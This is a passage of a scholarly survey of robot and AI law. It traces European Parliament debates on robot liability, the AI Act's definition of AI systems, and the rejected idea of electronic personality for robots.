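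In *Servers and Waiters* (2018), Ignacio Cofone tried to combine the two approaches. He treated Calo's qualities as matters of degree, so that courts could compare a particular machine with an animal, a child or a company without having to classify it as either a tool or a person. He concluded that a machine's legal treatment should depend on its emergence and social valence, but not on its embodiment.

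### Metaphors and human-like machines

Courts often decide new cases by comparison, and the choice of comparison can settle the result. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo notes that an American judge who thinks of an email as a letter will protect it better against a police search than one who thinks of it as a postcard. He reports that the US Food and Drug Administration likewise approved surgical robots by a faster route because they resembled keyhole surgery, and he cites work tracing problems with the robots to the differences between robotic and keyhole surgery.

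Metaphor was also central to the paper by Neil Richards and William Smart that opened the first We Robot. A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which academics recommend legal scholarship, praised the paper for containing hardly any actual legal problems. Richards and Smart had instead asked how lawyers come to understand a technology before applying any law to it. In a companion paper for engineers, *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) warned that lawyers would write the laws on robots according to their own idea of what a robot is, and that roboticists therefore needed to choose their metaphors carefully when talking to lawmakers.

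Richards and Smart wanted to get rid of one metaphor entirely. They call it the "Android Fallacy", the idea that robots are just like people, or that a robot with a human shape differs in any way that matters from one without. Giving the hospital's linen robot a face and a friendly voice would not affect the software that learned to speed up, or who could have prevented the accident. But visitors may then feel that the robot was careless, and a judge may be tempted to ask what it knew or wanted.

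Calo would agree that the robot doesn't want anything, but he thought the law must still account for how people respond to its face. Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different questions. People's response matters when deciding whether a manufacturer exploited a lonely person's trust, for example, but not when deciding who should pay for a hip injury.

The definition of a robot that Richards and Smart proposed is in tension with their warning. They defined a robot as a built system that "displays both physical and mental agency" but is not biologically alive. As Leenes and colleagues point out, the system only has to appear to an outside observer to have agency. Whether something is a robot would therefore depend partly on the kind of impression that Richards and Smart wanted lawyers to distrust. Leenes and colleagues, who had worked together on RoboLaw, preferred to define a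 robot as a thing that executes a program to carry out a task. This definition does not depend on impressions, but it classifies traffic lights as robots, as they acknowledge, and no legislator would want a robot law to cover them.

### European doubts about a single robot law

RoboLaw's researchers had by then taken their doubts to the European Parliament. Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini wrote a paper for its legal affairs committee, which appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*, a collection for a workshop in September 2014 (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues 2014). They advised the committee that the case for new rules should depend on how an application affects society and fundamental rights, and not mainly on whether the machine can operate autonomously or learn. A cash dispenser works unattended and deals with people all day, yet nobody thinks it needs a special legal regime. An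 artificial limb may have little autonomy, but it matters a great deal to the wearer's dignity and independence.

Bertolini and Palmerini called this a functional approach. Care robots, surgical robots and prostheses have little in common technically, but all of them can protect health or help people take part in society, so the law might reasonably favour all of them. Bertolini and Palmerini described looking instead for "the laws of robots" as "a mere science fiction exercise".

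Members of Parliament did not follow this part of the advice. Their 2017 resolution covered robotics as a whole, from drones to care robots, and asked for a directive. In *Regulating Robotics in Europe*, Palmerini (2017) used Easterbrook's "law of the horse" argument to criticise the resolution. Palmerini argued that existing EU rules already covered most robots, and that a single law for all of them would be either vague or unworkable. Such a law might also discriminate, by holding robots back or by favouring them over other products that do the same job.

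Palmerini accepted that some law would have to change. An international convention on road traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver, which seemed to keep fully driverless cars off public roads. Palmerini thought the remedy belonged in traffic law, because driverless cars share almost no legally relevant features with other robots. Where many kinds of product share a feature, such as an internet connection, Palmerini preferred a "horizontal" rule for that feature that covers robots and other products alike. On liability, Palmerini came close to Calo despite criticizing exceptionalism, and thought that emergence might justify different rules. The usual rules make people answer for what they control, and Palmerini conceded that robots which learn and act without supervision may not be under anyone's control in the required sense.

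This European position resembles regulation by use, in which the duties on a machine depend on what it is for. The AI Act largely works this way, reserving its main requirements for certain uses and products. Software that ranks job applicants, for instance, has to meet standards that would not apply to the same techniques in a video game. These texts do not establish that the position influenced the Act, however, because the EU already regulated medical devices according to their intended purpose. The Act also departs from Bertolini and Palmerini's 2014 advice against a single law for a whole technology, even though most of its duties depend on use.

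### From smart robot to AI system

A law covering a whole technology has to define it, and the EU's definition changed completely within a few years. Parliament's 2017 definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support" and the absence of life "in the biological sense". Richards and Smart had used the latter phrase in their own definition. Someone in Parliament may have read them, but the phrase is ordinary enough for two people to choose it independently.

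EU policy soon extended beyond machines with a physical body. In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy that counted search engines and voice assistants as AI, alongside robots and self-driving cars. Parliament dropped its requirement of a physical body in October 2020, when it asked for liability rules covering AI systems that could be pure software or part of a device. The Commission's draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, defined an AI system as software that is developed with certain listed techniques and generates outputs such as predictions or decisions.

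This new definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as one that pursues "a given set of human-defined objectives", and the Commission used the same words in its 2021 draft. The OECD revised its text in November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the Act, and the final law of 2024 follows the revision closely. In both, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The legislators also stated in the preamble that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations.

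The OECD's input, inference and output resemble Calo's sensing, processing and acting, probably because both draw on computer science. The OECD's experts built on a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and Calo took his three steps from earlier writing on robotics and AI. Nothing in the OECD's wording suggests that it came from robot law.

The Act's definition therefore drops embodiment, one of Calo's three qualities. The linen robot's navigation software is an AI system, but a program that allocates hospital beds might be one too. Emergence survives in a weaker form. The definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptation optional, as the Commission confirmed in guidelines of February 2025, just as learning had been optional for the smart robot. A system can also draw inferences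 and run unsupervised while behaving quite predictably, so the definition covers emergent machines but is not limited to them. The definition leaves out social valence, which matters in the Act only in particular situations, such as when a provider has to make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system.

General-purpose AI models are even further from Calo's list. The Act defines them by their "significant generality", meaning that they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build them into many other systems. The definition does not include a body, autonomy or adaptation. Generality is also awkward for the European critics. Bertolini and Palmerini wanted legislators to begin with the application, but a model that can draft a contract, write software or help steer a robot has no particular application when its developer releases it. Palmerini's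 horizontal rule for a shared technological feature suits such a model better, as does Balkin's warning that people will keep finding new uses for a technology, though neither was writing about these models.

### New proposals to classify machines

Since the AI Act, scholars have returned to the question of what kind of thing a robot is, partly because companies have begun to sell humanoid robots for the home and AI agents that carry out long tasks. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", under which sufficiently capable agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons. Ning and Ding go further and propose a complete classification in *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026). They object that the AI Act focuses on what a system does and neglects what it is.

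Huansheng Ning and Jianguo Ding propose that assessors score each machine as minimal, moderate or deep in computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking. The scores would place the machine in one of three classes.

| Class | Examples | Proposed legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | Industrial robot arms, diagnostic AI | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
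| Socially-Aware Interactors | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care for makers and deployers, and limited rights for the machine |
| CPST-Integrated Agents (deep on all four dimensions) | Possible future general AI, autonomous city systems | A qualified form of legal personality |

The social score would carry the most weight, and assessors would measure it partly by asking the people who live or work with the machine. They would repeat the assessment, for instance after a major software update. A cleaning robot could then change class without any technical alteration if it became an old person's main companion. A classification based only on the maker's intended purpose could easily miss this, so Ning and Ding have found a real weakness in regulation by use. They want an international standard in place before the EU reviews the AI Act in 2027.

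Embodiment is one of four dimensions in this scheme, and a machine can reach the middle class without it. The most important dimension is close to Calo's social valence, which the Act's definition leaves out. An AI-controlled surgical robot will normally have to meet the Act's main safety requirements, whereas the specific duty for deepfakes is to label them. Ning and Ding are therefore unfair to the Act when they complain that it treats a surgical robot and a deepfake generator as comparable.

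Their middle category raises a harder problem. The limited rights they would give a companion robot include protection against "arbitrary deactivation". They base this on the robot's role in someone's life and don't claim that it has feelings, so they presumably mean to protect an owner who has grown attached to it. Requiring the manufacturer not to withdraw the service without good reason would protect that owner just as well, and nobody would have to argue about a robot's rights before switching off a dangerous one.

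## How research reached the European Parliament's 2017 resolution

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which deals with civil law and the ethics of new technology, used parts of Bertolini and Palmerini's work but did not follow their advice against a single robot law. Over the next two and a half years, the committee set up a working group, published a draft, commissioned a study and debated hundreds of amendments. The whole Parliament voted on the result in February 2017. The records of these stages show where some of the resolution's sentences came from and who rewrote them.

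### From the workshop to the draft

The committee held its workshop on 24 September 2014, a few months after the European elections, to brief members on issues likely to come up in the new term. Robotics was one of five topics. In the collection by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini and Palmerini proposed separating two aims that liability law combines, making products safe and compensating the injured. European standards bodies would write detailed technical standards for each type of robot, such as artificial arms, and update them often. Manufacturers that met the standards might then have some protection from lawsuits, while insurance or a fund paid the victims.

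The lawyers Bertolini and Palmerini also wanted care robots to carry "black boxes" that recorded each robot's sensor data and the actions it selected. Surgical robots such as the da Vinci already stored such data, but hospitals and patients could not normally access it. The two lawyers thought the law should give patients access after an operation, since patients might need the data as evidence in court.

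On 20 January 2015 the committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence, mainly to draft civil law rules. The group included members of the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. Delvaux (2016) wrote in *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* that the group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds" and that their contributions were in the text. Delvaux did not name any of these experts.

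The committee's rapporteur was Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats. In her draft report of 31 May 2016, she asked the Commission to propose a directive based on strict liability, with an EU register of advanced robots and a new European agency. The draft also covered robots' effects on jobs and taxes, and included a Charter on Robotics, a set of ethical codes for engineers, researchers and users.

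Meanwhile, Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, was sponsoring a study on the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", a term for machines, such as robots, that connect software to the physical world. Parliament cited the study in its resolution and credited STOA's staff with helping to draw up the Charter. Delvaux's draft did not mention the study, but it already contained nearly the whole Charter, so most of that help must have come before the end of May 2016. Members of another committee also cited the study, for a forecast that digital technology could add €1.25 trillion in value to European manufacturing in 2025.

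The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a further study from Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar. The study, *European civil law rules in robotics*, describes Delvaux's draft of 31 May in its summary, so it could have influenced the amendments but was not a source for the draft.

### What the drafters took from RoboLaw

The resolution shares some wording with RoboLaw's final summary. Delvaux's draft shared more, but members later cut some of those passages. The first four rows of this table compare the parliamentary texts with the summary published by CORDIS, and the last row compares them with Bertolini and Palmerini's workshop paper.

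| Subject | RoboLaw researchers | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability of the robot itself | Robots "cannot be held liable themselves" | Robots "cannot be held liable per se" | Same as the draft (recital AD) |
| Strict liability of owners and others | "if the robot can be qualified as a dangerous object" | "if, for example, the robot were categorised as a dangerous object" | Example removed |
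| Intellectual property | "no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics" | Same words | Same words (paragraph 18) |
| Works created by robots | How to apply the test of an "own intellectual creation" | Request for criteria for an "own intellectual creation" | Removed |
| Surgeons who use robots | "minimal professional requirements" | "minimum professional requirements" | Same as the draft (paragraph 33) |

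The passage on surgeons is the most informative because it is a recommendation, while the other borrowed passages mostly describe existing law. It comes from a workshop paper that the committee had requested, and both that paper and the draft also refer to "the highest degree of professional competence" and to protecting patients' health. This is good evidence that RoboLaw's researchers persuaded Parliament to make a recommendation. Members stressed the need to define minimum requirements, but they did not ask for the European certificate that the researchers had proposed.

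RoboLaw's summary may also be the source of part of Parliament's definition of a smart robot. Delvaux amended the draft to say that such a robot "is not alive in the biological sense". The summary uses almost the same words in a description of robots that closely follows the definition in Richards and Smart's We Robot paper. Parliament's drafters were already using other wording from the summary, so they probably found this phrase there too. If so, the phrase reached Parliament from an American conference paper through a European project, although nobody in Parliament cited either source.

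The drafters borrowed RoboLaw's description of the law but drew bolder conclusions from it. RoboLaw's researchers thought legal uncertainty might require legislation, and that the right response was "not straightforward". Delvaux wrote that the ordinary rules were insufficient. The draft also claimed that the product liability directive covered only "manufacturing defects", and Parliament kept this claim. It is wrong, because unsafe design can also make a product defective, as Bertolini and Palmerini had assumed in their paper. The mistake leaves out the argument that the visitor injured by the hospital robot could use.

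### How members changed the liability rules

A rapporteur has to find a majority for the draft, and the other political groups appoint "shadow rapporteurs" to negotiate changes. Six other committees gave opinions on robotics. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, counts 926 amendments to the file, including those to the opinions. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October, contains the first 132 amendments to Delvaux's draft, with the names of the members who proposed them. Some were about style. Two sets of members tried to delete the first recital, about Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, but it stayed in the text.

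The most important change was to strict liability. Delvaux had wanted it to apply "as a rule", so that an injured person would have to prove only the damage and that the robot caused it. In the resolution, Parliament instead asked the Commission to assess whether strict liability or a "risk management approach" was better. Delvaux proposed this change herself, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, and Parliament adopted the new wording almost unchanged.

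The amendment includes no explanation, but other members sought similar changes. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister, proposed deleting a suggestion elsewhere in the draft that strict liability might be the best starting point, and the resolution follows her version. Therese Comodini Cachia, shadow rapporteur for the centre-right European People's Party, wanted to add that researchers and innovators in robotics thought it might be too early for a liability framework. Her party colleagues Michał Boni and Tadeusz Zwiefka supported this. Parliament did not adopt the sentence, but the proposal shows that the robotics sector's objections had reached members whose votes Delvaux needed.

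Parliament explained the risk management approach in a single paragraph. Liability would depend on who was able, in certain circumstances, to "minimise risks and deal with negative impacts", rather than on who had acted negligently. For the hospital robot, this could be the hospital, which can keep visitors out of the corridor, or the manufacturer, which can limit the robot's speed. Parliament did not explain how to choose between them or what the visitor would have to prove. The approach also overlaps with strict liability, because a law can make the person best able to control a risk strictly liable for it. The change mainly left the Commission to choose between the two approaches.

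Members also reversed a rule for dividing responsibility. In Delvaux's draft, the greater a robot's autonomy or ability to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". The responsibility of its "teacher" would grow with the length of its "education". The hospital and the manufacturer would have owed less because their robot could learn a dangerous habit. Part of the damage would have gone unpaid unless the robot itself could pay, so the rule made sense only with Delvaux's proposal for electronic persons.

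Under the resolution, the more autonomous a robot is, the more responsibility its trainer bears, and for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". This is better for the victim but hard to apply. Parliament also warned against confusing skills that a robot acquires through training with skills it develops by itself. Nobody trained the hospital robot to speed up at the corner. Its trainer might be the hospital where it learned to do so or the engineers who wrote the learning software, or it may have had no trainer in Parliament's sense.

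Many smaller amendments made robots sound less like people. Delvaux had called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. Comodini Cachia and Zwiefka proposed asking instead whether the ordinary rules were sufficient and how to clarify the liability of the humans involved. Parliament used most of their wording. Max Andersson, a Green, changed robots' "independent decisions" to "quasi-independent" ones. Angel Dzhambazki, of the European Conservatives and Reformists, had written about machines with the capacity to "think", which became a capacity "to be trained". Delvaux's own amendments replaced "education" with "training", and a robot's harmful "behaviour" with its harmful "functioning". Electronic personality remained in the text, but as a long-term possibility.

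These compromises left the resolution inconsistent. One recital, which Comodini Cachia, Boni and Zwiefka wrote, says that existing liability rules apply to damage caused by robots. The next, from Delvaux's draft, says that the traditional rules "will not suffice" where a robot can make autonomous decisions.

### Jobs, taxes and human survival

Delvaux had warned that robots might take over a large part of human work and make social security systems unaffordable if taxation did not change. In the draft, she therefore proposed requiring companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots in place of staff, and what share of their revenue came from robotics and AI. She also asked governments to seriously consider a general basic income. She did not propose a robot tax as such, but the draft linked company reporting to "taxation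 and social security contributions", and the figures would have made such a tax possible. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, wanted Parliament to go further and examine a tax on robots' work or a fee for using them.

Others wanted to remove the subject. Comodini Cachia and Dzhambazki each proposed deleting the reference to the current basis of taxation. Kallas and two other liberals, Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed replacing the whole warning with a more optimistic passage. They wrote that robots might not automatically replace jobs, that automation could bring production back to Europe, and that employment grows faster in occupations that use computers more. Parliament adopted this passage almost word for word. Schaake and van Miltenburg, without Kallas, also suggested a European debate on a universal basic income. Parliament rejected the idea of a robot tax and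 dropped both the disclosure duty and the basic income. It asked the Commission to monitor which jobs were appearing and disappearing, and to study what different scenarios would mean for social security.

Members also shortened a warning about advanced AI. Delvaux's draft had said that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if nobody prepared for this, it could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and even "to ensure the survival of the species". Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg wanted to delete the recital. Axel Voss, a German member, proposed keeping the prediction but removing the passage about the threat to humanity. Delvaux proposed keeping that passage and changing "a few decades" to "a long-term perspective". Notis Marias, a Greek member, wanted to mention the physicist Stephen Hawking's objections to the development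 of AI.

The resolution combines Delvaux's longer timescale with Voss's cut. It states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, and leaves out the main reason Delvaux gave for worrying about human control. Yet Parliament demanded human control more firmly than Delvaux had, adding to the draft that humans should have control over intelligent machines "at all times".

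### The votes

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the amended report on 12 January 2017, with 17 of the 21 members present in favour, according to Genethique's *European Parliament* (2017), a bioethics website's article criticising the report. The whole Parliament debated it on 15 February and voted the next day. Parltrack lists 27 votes on individual amendments and passages, besides the vote on the whole resolution. Eleven of these were on recitals, which have no legal effect even in a binding law, so members evidently cared about how Parliament described robots as well as what it requested.

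Published accounts differ on the final result. Parltrack lists 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, while other accounts list 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. One count may belong to a different vote on the same day, so neither can be treated as settled. Both exceed the required majority of all members, then 376 of 751, though the second does so by only 20 votes.

Parliament also ran a public consultation on robotics, but it was still open when members voted, so its results could not have influenced the resolution.

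### What Parliament asked for

Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robotics, accompanied by guidelines and codes of conduct, to address legal questions foreseeable over the next ten to fifteen years. It wanted to begin with liability. It said that, whatever system the Commission chose, people should not receive less compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent had caused it. Parliament listed six options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and electronic personality.

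The resolution also asked for common definitions and a register of advanced robots. Delvaux had called for a European agency for robotics and AI with "a proper budget", but said the proposals would have no financial implications. Parliament asked the Commission only to consider creating an agency, and acknowledged that a new one would cost money.

Much of the rest deals with particular machines. Parliament thought cars needed common rules most urgently. It asked the Commission to examine whether drones should carry tracking devices, and insisted that a human surgeon must always take the final decision on treatment by a surgical robot. It warned that replacing human carers with robots could dehumanise care. For people with robotic limbs or similar devices, it suggested that manufacturers deposit their designs and source code with independent bodies, so that someone could still repair a device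 after its maker stopped supporting it. These passages come close to the case-by-case method that Bertolini and Palmerini had recommended.

The Charter on Robotics has four parts: a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. The engineers' code starts with four principles familiar from medical ethics. Robots should act in people's best interests and not harm them, people should be free to decide how they interact with robots, and the benefits of robotics should be fairly distributed. The code adds more technical principles, such as reversibility, which it describes as a necessary condition of control. A robot should be able to identify which of its actions it can undo, and how, so that a user can return to an earlier, safe stage of the work. The hospital robot could reverse a delivery to the wrong ward, but not an injury such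 as a broken hip.

The designers' licence is more specific. Designers should build in obvious "kill switches", make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions, and ensure that people can recognise a robot as a robot. They should also obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. The users' licence forbids collecting personal information without explicit consent or turning a robot into a weapon. It also permits people to use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", a condition that the designer has to meet.

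Parliament added in the final text that the Charter's framework should be drafted in consultation with a European research project on robotics and neuroscience, and that such a project should also be involved in decisions on liability. It did not name a project, and RoboLaw had ended in 2014. Parliament wanted the Commission to take the Charter's principles into account when proposing laws on robots. However, the engineers' code was voluntary, and Parliament named no authority to issue or enforce the licences.

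## Electronic personality: the proposal, the opposition and its abandonment

In its 2017 resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to study six liability options, the last of which was to make some robots legal persons. This option became the best-known part of the resolution, although it filled only one sub-paragraph and Parliament did not endorse it. Many critics attacked the idea of robots with human rights, but the sub-paragraph was about who pays for damage.

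### What Parliament asked the Commission to study

In the European Parliament's draft report of May 2016, Delvaux proposed a status under which the most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage they caused, but she did not list the rights. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, quotes the text that Parliament adopted nine months later. Members had deferred the new status to "in the long run" and removed the phrase about rights and obligations, so the only duty they named was to make good any damage. Delvaux had wanted electronic personality to apply wherever robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with other people, but the final version said only that it would "possibly" apply in those cases.

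The other options in Delvaux's draft suggest how the status could have worked. A robot would have a compensation fund, and the manufacturer, programmer, owner and user could pay into it in different proportions, once at sale or throughout the robot's life. The fund could also receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. Anyone dealing with the robot could use its number in the EU register to look up who had contributed and how much the fund would pay.

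The visitor whose hip the hospital robot broke could therefore have found the robot's number and claimed from its fund. Contributors to the fund would have had limited liability only for property damage. If the robot had also crushed the visitor's laptop, she could have recovered its value only up to the fund's limit, but her claim for the hip would have had no such limit. Critics of electronic personality seldom mention this distinction, which protects accident victims' most important claims, those for injury.

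The fund, the register and the limit on liability were separate options, and none of them required the robot to be a legal person. A car, for example, is registered and insured but does not owe compensation. Personality would have made the robot itself owe the compensation and perhaps own the fund. Delvaux did not explain whether the robot's debt would replace the manufacturer's or exist alongside it, and most of the later argument was about this question.

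### Two reasons for making a machine a person

Delvaux's reason for proposing personality was instrumental, in Chesterman's terms, because the purpose was compensation. An inherent reason, such as the machine's consciousness, would need different evidence. Solum had explored both kinds of reason in 1992 in his thought experiments about a trustee and constitutional rights.

In the first, a program advises a human trustee on investments. It does this so well that the trustee comes to approve whatever it recommends, and eventually someone setting up a trust appoints the program alone to save the human's fee. Solum considered two main objections. One was that a trustee who mismanages the money has to make good the loss, and a program has no money. Solum answered that insurance could cover the loss. The other was that a trustee has to use judgement when something unexpected happens, such as a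 lawsuit or a change in the family's circumstances. Solum answered that the terms of the trust could hand such decisions to a human. Both answers are practical and do not depend on whether the program has a mind. However, the second relies on a human for the hard cases, so the program is a trustee only while things go as planned.

In the other thought experiment, a program claims constitutional rights for its own sake, for example under the amendment that abolished slavery in the United States. The objections are that only humans can have such rights, that a program lacks something essential such as consciousness, feelings or free will, and that it ought to belong to whoever made it. Solum did not think any of these settled the question in advance. On ownership, for instance, parents make their children but do not own them. Solum thought there would be good reason to treat a program as a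 person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science showed that the processes behind its behaviour were fairly similar to those of a human mind. An insurance policy would have no bearing on this claim, though it matters in the trustee case, where cognitive science does not.

In their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White examined the practical consequences of treating programs as legal agents. They drew on the law of agency, under which an employee or broker can make contracts that bind the person they work for. If the law treats a shopping program as a tool, its operator is bound by everything it does, including absurd mistakes. Treating it as an agent would bind the operator only to what the program had, or appeared to have, authority to do. A seller who accepts an order for ten thousand printers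 from a program that has always bought two might then have to bear the loss.

Chopra and White did not think this required personality, but they saw no conceptual obstacle to granting it. They distinguished independent legal persons from dependent ones, such as young children and companies, which need somebody else to act for them. A program could begin as a dependent person. They saw whether to take this step as a practical decision for society, rather than a fact about programs that lawyers could discover.

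Bertolini and Palmerini brought a similar functional version to Parliament in their 2014 paper for the Legal Affairs Committee. After the vote, Bertolini restated it in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017). He rejected personhood based on what robots are, because he saw no reasonable technical, philosophical or legal basis for it. He thought personhood as a legal tool, equivalent to that of companies, might be open for discussion in some cases, and he read Parliament's proposal this way. The purpose would be to make certain devices easier to register, insure and manage. He was thinking particularly of AI without a body, which is odd, because Parliament's definition of a smart robot required one.

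### Nevejans's study and the open letter

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee received its most detailed criticism from a study it had commissioned. In that study, completed in October 2016, Nathalie Nevejans called the idea of a robot's legal personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She recognised that Delvaux had not based the idea on consciousness and had a "simple operational objective" of making robots liable. But she argued that legal personality would not achieve even that.

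Nevejans told the committee that a company can act in law only because there are people behind it. If there is also a person behind the robot, she argued, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing, since the victim could sue the human. If there is nobody behind it, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to take part in legal life by itself, which she thought would be impossible for a long time. She added that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

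The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because companies also have people behind them and the legal fiction is still useful. A customer can sue a company without finding out which of its five hundred employees made the mistake. The patient in Calo's example, injured by several robots with parts from different firms, has the same difficulty finding the right defendant. But Nevejans's remark about insurance addresses this, because if the law requires one insurer to pay for whatever the robot does, the patient already has a single place to claim.

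Nevejans also warned about the rights that might come with electronic personality. She suggested that an agricultural robot could demand leave, or that a care robot could ask for a salary before looking after an old person. This went too far, because different kinds of legal person have different rights, as Solum had pointed out. Companies, for example, have no right to holidays. Delvaux had nevertheless invited the criticism by writing of "specific rights" without defining them and by allowing robots to be paid for their services.

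Nevejans's advice included banning the expression "robots' liability" because it implied that the robot itself was liable. In its final resolution, Parliament referred to civil liability for damage caused by robots. She probably influenced this wording, although several members were removing human-sounding language at the same time.

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, also opposed any legal status for robots. It saw an unacceptable risk of moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else pays for the harm. A manufacturer whose liability ends with a payment into a fund has less reason to test its robots for dangerous behaviour.

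The best-known protest was an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. It had 156 signatories from 14 European countries when the news site Politico reported on it on 11 April, among them roboticists, lawyers, ethicists and company directors. Nevejans was one of the people behind it. The signatories wrote that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and had a picture of them distorted by science fiction. They then went through three existing models of legal status and argued that none would fit:

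- The natural person, or human being. A robot would then have rights to dignity, pay or citizenship, in conflict with European human rights law.
- The legal entity, such as a company. This requires humans to represent and direct it, and a robot would have none.
- The trust of English and American law. This is highly complex, would not solve the problem of liability, and still needs a human trustee in the last resort.

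The signatories were right to reject the natural person as a model, but Parliament had not proposed to give robots human rights. The other two objections prove less than the signatories claimed, because a legislator could require every registered robot to have a human administrator, as companies have directors. That requirement would be a problem only if the aim was to do without humans altogether. Parliament had also asked whether the law needed a new category, so the failure of three existing ones does not settle the question. Pagallo adds that their list of categories is incomplete, because scholars had been discussing registers, insurance and other arrangements for years.

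The signatories' remark about capabilities is now more outdated than the rest of the letter. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which few people expected in 2018. But greater capability does not make a machine better able to pay compensation, and a person hurt by it still needs to find someone with money.

### Robots as shields

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made the strongest practical objection the year before, in *Of, For, and By the People*. They were willing to treat personality as a legal device that need not reflect anything about the robot, and asked whether granting it would do more good than harm. They warned that people could use robots "to insulate themselves from liability", and that robots could violate people's rights without anyone being held responsible. Pagallo quotes both warnings.

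To illustrate the first abuse, suppose the maker of the hospital robot registers each machine as an electronic person and gives it €20,000. The visitor's broken hip costs her €90,000 in treatment and lost earnings. She wins her case against the robot, receives the €20,000, and has no claim against the manufacturer. This leads to the second abuse. Once the robot's money is gone, it can't pay damages for further injuries, and neither prison nor shame would deter it from causing them.

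Owners can abuse a company's legal personality in much the same way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided by New York's highest court in 1966, a taxi had hit a pedestrian. According to the complaint, the man behind the business had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The court would not let the victim reach the owner's personal wealth merely because the company had so little. Courts are reluctant to hold owners liable in this way, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil".

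The shield objection is therefore partly an objection to limited liability in general, and anyone who accepts it for companies has to explain why it would be worse for robots. One good explanation is that society would get less in return for the risk. Limited liability encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run, but the hospital and the robot's manufacturer are usually companies already, so their investors have this protection. A second shield around each robot would attract little new investment and would put the companies' own assets out of the victim's reach. Another good explanation is that the people who make a company's decisions can lose their jobs or go to prison. The robot's speed at the corner depends on engineers and managers, who will take more care if their own firm has to pay.

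Legislators could reduce the danger with rules that they already apply to cars and companies. They could base the robot's minimum capital or insurance on the harm it might do rather than its price, and let the victim claim directly from the insurer. They could forbid owners to take money out of the fund and require them to refill it after a payment. Karnow's registry would have charged higher premiums as a program's intelligence and reach increased, giving developers a reason to limit the risk in advance. The most effective rule would be to keep the manufacturer and the owner liable for anything the fund could not pay.

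That last rule removes the shield, but it also removes most of the reason for making the robot a person. The victim can claim from an insurer, a fund and a solvent company, so it makes no difference to her whether the robot formally owes the money too. Personality could still be useful for a machine with no identifiable owner, or for a program that earns and spends on its own account, but the care robots, drones and cars that concerned Parliament are neither.

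### Agents without personality

Pagallo thought that both sides had confused legal personhood with legal agency. The law can treat a machine as a person with its own rights and duties, as an agent whose acts create rights and obligations for others, or as a source of damage for which humans are responsible. Parliament did not make clear whether by "electronic persons" it meant persons, agents or both. In Pagallo's view, the signatories of the open letter then used good arguments against treating machines as persons to reject treating them as agents as well.

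An entity can have either status without the other. Pagallo's example is the European Union, which acted in the world for almost two decades before it acquired legal personality. Conversely, small children are full legal persons although nobody holds them to their contracts, and a river in New Zealand has legal personality although it cannot do anything wrong. A robot's ability to negotiate a contract therefore implies nothing about its legal personality, and although current robots have no feelings, the law can still give effect to the contracts they conclude.

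Pagallo looked to ancient Rome for a way to make such agents accountable. Roman law treated enslaved people as property, yet they ran shops and conducted trade. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, money or property to do business with. People who traded with the slave could claim up to the value of the *peculium*, but could not touch the master's remaining wealth. Pagallo saw the same need in business with robots to protect owners from being ruined by their machines' decisions, and to protect the people who deal with those machines.

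The *peculium* avoids personality, but the shield objection still applies because the *peculium* also limits what the owner has to pay. That limit is tolerable in a contract, since a wholesaler can check the size of the fund and refuse to deal with a robot that has only €500 behind it. The visitor at the corner never chose to deal with the linen robot and had no chance to check its fund. A limited fund is therefore much easier to defend for trading programs than for machines that move among strangers, whatever the law calls it.

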